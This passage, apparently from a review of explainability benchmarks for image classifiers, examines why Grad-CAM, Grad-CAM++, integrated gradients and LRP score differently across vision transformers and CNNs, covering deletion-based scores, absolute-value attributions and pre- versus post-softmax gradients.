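If flat features are the cause, Grad-CAM may still correctly measure how much each cell of the feature map contributes to the score, even when the cell's value depends on a distant part of the image. The error would then come from enlarging the grid and laying it over the image.

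The instability of Grad-CAM++ has a more specific explanation. Its weight for a cell is

α = D₂ / (2D₂ + D₃·ΣA)

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to the cell, and ΣA is the sum of the activations in the feature map. The denominator can come close to zero. If D₂ is 1, the weight is 100 when D₃·ΣA is −1.99 and −100 when it is −2.01, so a tiny change in the image can reverse the weight.

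Nishankar and colleagues expect this to happen mainly where attention connects all positions at once. They changed 100 images slightly and measured how much the maps changed. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, the median change was the same for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On ViT-B/16, the median was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, and the Grad-CAM++ map for the worst image changed by 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. These results fit the explanation, but on EfficientViT the two methods had similar medians, so instability doesn't explain why Grad-CAM++ points at the wrong place on about half of the images there.

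Their explanations involving windows are less convincing. They suggest that Swin's windows harm gradient methods by restricting how gradients pass between positions, but integrated gradients did just as badly on ViT-B/16, which has no windows. They also suggest that noise pushes image patches across window boundaries, which would make VarGrad unstable on Swin-B. But Swin assigns patches to windows by position, and noise changes only pixel values, so this can't happen as described.

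### Attention types without AttnLRP or rollout

Nishankar and colleagues report scores for attention rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16. They treat both methods as undefined on the other five kinds of attention: windowed, spatial-reduction, multi-axis, the convolutional hybrid and linear. Rollout needs a class token, which none of those backbones has. They left out AttnLRP's results because its software has no specific rules for these kinds of attention and would fall back on generic ones. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 0.83 in the pointing game, and rollout scored 0.64, barely above chance.

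The label "undefined" for AttnLRP reflects limits of the available software more than limits of the method. Windowed attention is ordinary softmax attention over fewer positions, so the existing rules should work within each window. You et al. have applied AttnLRP to linear attention, though the attributions depended on the order of multiplication.

### Predicting the effect of deleting a patch

Localisation measures can't show whether the network used the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* also includes two measures of how well attributions predict changes in the output, but neither reliably separated the methods. One alters random sets of 224 pixels and correlates the change in output with the attributions. The average correlations were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). A set of 224 pixels is less than half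 a percent of the image, so altering it probably has little effect on the output.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use larger deletions. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide the image into 16 patches.
2. Blank out one patch at a time and measure how far the logit of the target class falls.
3. Add up the attributions inside each patch.
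4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all images.

The rank correlation makes networks comparable because it uses only the order of the patches. Doubling all of a network's outputs, for example, doesn't change it. The pixel-flipping score depends on how fast the output falls, so a change in a network's confidence can change the score even if the attributions are no better.

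A network may also react to a blank patch simply because it was not trained on any. Hesse and colleagues therefore train each network further on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the images. The test uses the same mixture of complete and blanked images as the training. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position does not indicate the class.

Among methods for standard networks, integrated gradients with a baseline of random pixels scored highest on ResNet-50, at 0.255, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.236. The table shows how the results changed when Hesse and colleagues replaced attributions with their absolute values.

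| Method on ResNet-50 | Signed values | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Gradient × input | 0.070 | 0.103 |

Signed values did better for both versions of integrated gradients. They did worse for gradient × input and for two variants that average over noisy copies of the image, all of which had low scores anyway.

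Taking the absolute values of attributions loses information when part of an image counts against the class. Suppose that deleting each of four patches lowers the logit by 3, 1, 0.4 and −0.2 respectively, so the logit rises for the last patch. Attributions of 2, 2.5, 0.1 and −1 have a rank correlation of 0.8 with these effects. If we take the attributions' absolute values, the last patch ranks third and the correlation drops to 0.6.

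Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all attributions before scoring them, so the pixel with the highest value in the pointing game may be the strongest evidence against the class. This step has little effect on Grad-CAM, which normally sets negative values to zero, but it may have lowered the scores of integrated gradients. It could explain some of integrated gradients' poor results on transformers. It can't explain all of them, because the method scored 0.90 or more on four other backbones with the same treatment.

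### Results by architecture

Hesse and colleagues found that attribution methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The methods' ranking stayed fairly stable across the three models. Scores also fell steadily from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and most methods did worse on a wider version of ResNet-50.

They also tested a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, and another without batch normalisation or bias terms. Every method scored higher without batch normalisation, and almost all improved again when the biases were removed too. The same changes improved the scores of almost every method on VGG-16. Removing these components made ResNet-50 slightly less accurate. After the additional training, the standard network classified 76.9% of images correctly, the one without batch normalisation 75.1%, and the one without either 73.3%.

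These are separately trained networks, so the improvement doesn't show that the batch normalisation layer itself makes attributions less accurate. Merging that layer into its neighbours doesn't change the function the network computes, so gradient × input and integrated gradients give the same results. If those methods do better on a network trained without the layer, that network must have learned a different function.

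Removing biases should improve attributions somewhat, because a ReLU network without biases or normalisation satisfies f(c·x) = c·f(x) for any positive c. Its gradient is therefore the same along the line from zero to the image, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input. None of the output comes from biases, but the attributions can still divide it wrongly between patches.

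### Before or after the softmax

An image classifier turns its logits into probabilities with a final softmax, and users can attribute either one. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show how the two gradients are related. If zᵢ is the logit of class i and yᵢ its probability, then

∂y_c/∂x = y_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ yᵢ·∂zᵢ/∂x)

The probability of class c depends on its logit relative to the other logits. A pixel that raises every logit equally therefore receives credit for the logit of "cat" but none for the probability of "cat".

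Lerma and Lucas generally prefer explaining the probability rather than the logit, because the usual training loss depends on the probability. They except methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients almost vanish when the network is very confident. In Hesse and colleagues' test, however, attributing the probability lowered the score of almost every method on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But their score measures the fall in the logit. An accurate attribution of the probability can rank the patches differently from their effects on the logit, so this result doesn't settle which output to explain.

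The choice also affects comparisons between networks. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept a backbone fixed and changed only the final classification layer. They built two versions of this layer that differed only by a vector added to the weights of every class. The added vector shifts all the logits for an image equally, so both versions give the same probabilities. They applied LRP to the logits, and one version scored 65.7% and the other 11.9% in the grid test, which measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the correct one of four photographs.

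LRP isn't necessarily wrong in either case. Each logit contains a part that is common to all classes and has no effect on the prediction, and LRP explains that part too. The usual loss, cross-entropy, doesn't determine how large the common part is, but binary cross-entropy does because it scores each class separately. Switching to binary cross-entropy raised LRP's grid score from 52% to 92% for a ResNet-50 that had learned its features without labels, using a method called DINO, and from 19% to 51% for the image part of CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text.

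Scores in these comparisons changed by 32 and 40 percentage points even though the backbones stayed the same. Nishankar and colleagues used publicly available trained networks, which can differ in their training loss as well as their layers, so some of the gaps between their backbones could come from the training.

### A failing method or a harder network?

Network size is another possible cause of those gaps. The eight backbones range from 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Hesse and colleagues found lower scores on larger networks even within the ResNet family. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They also ran the benchmark with a single random seed, which matters most for methods that add noise. VarGrad's sensitivity averaged 73.5 on Swin-B and 0.86 on PVT-v2, but a few extreme images dominate the Swin-B average.

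The single-deletion score suits some networks better than others, even though it measures the same thing on each. Suppose a network computes max(a, b) + c, where three patches supply a = 5, b = 5 and c = 1, and deleting a patch sets its value to zero. Deleting either of the first two patches doesn't change the output, because the other still supplies 5. Deleting the third lowers the output by 1. The Shapley values are 2.5, 2.5 and 1. They divide the output reasonably, but their rank correlation with the deletion effects is −1. On a network that computes a + b + c, the Shapley values would equal the deletion effects and get a perfect score.

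A deeper network may therefore score lower because its patches interact more, not because the attributions are worse. The result for BagNet-33, which bases its decision on small local features, supports this. Relying on local features limits how much distant patches can interact, and the network's built-in attributions scored 0.797, more than three times the score of the best method on ResNet-50.

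The additional training also changes the networks under test. Hesse and colleagues report that it hardly affected accuracy on complete images. It changed ResNet-50's probability for the target class by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The training still affected which method came first. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.342 to 0.236, while the score for integrated gradients with random baselines fell only from 0.261 to 0.255. Grad-CAM's lead without the training may have come from the network's reaction to unfamiliar blanks, or the training may have changed which patches the network relies on.

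Comparing several methods on the same network helps separate the two explanations. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM scored 0.55 in the pointing game, while integrated gradients scored 0.90 and VarGrad 0.92. This network's gradients evidently contain enough information to locate the object, so the problem lies with Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and integrated gradients 0.64, which suggests a problem with integrated gradients or with the use of absolute values.

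When nearly all methods get worse together, as they do on deeper ResNets, the cause is more likely to be the network or the test than the individual methods. But most of these methods rely on gradients, so they could share a weakness. In the single-deletion test, occlusion with the same 16 patches would need only 17 runs per image and score a perfect 1 on every network, because it measures the same effects the test uses as its reference. By this measure, a deeper network is harder to explain only for methods that try to predict the effects of deletion without deleting anything.
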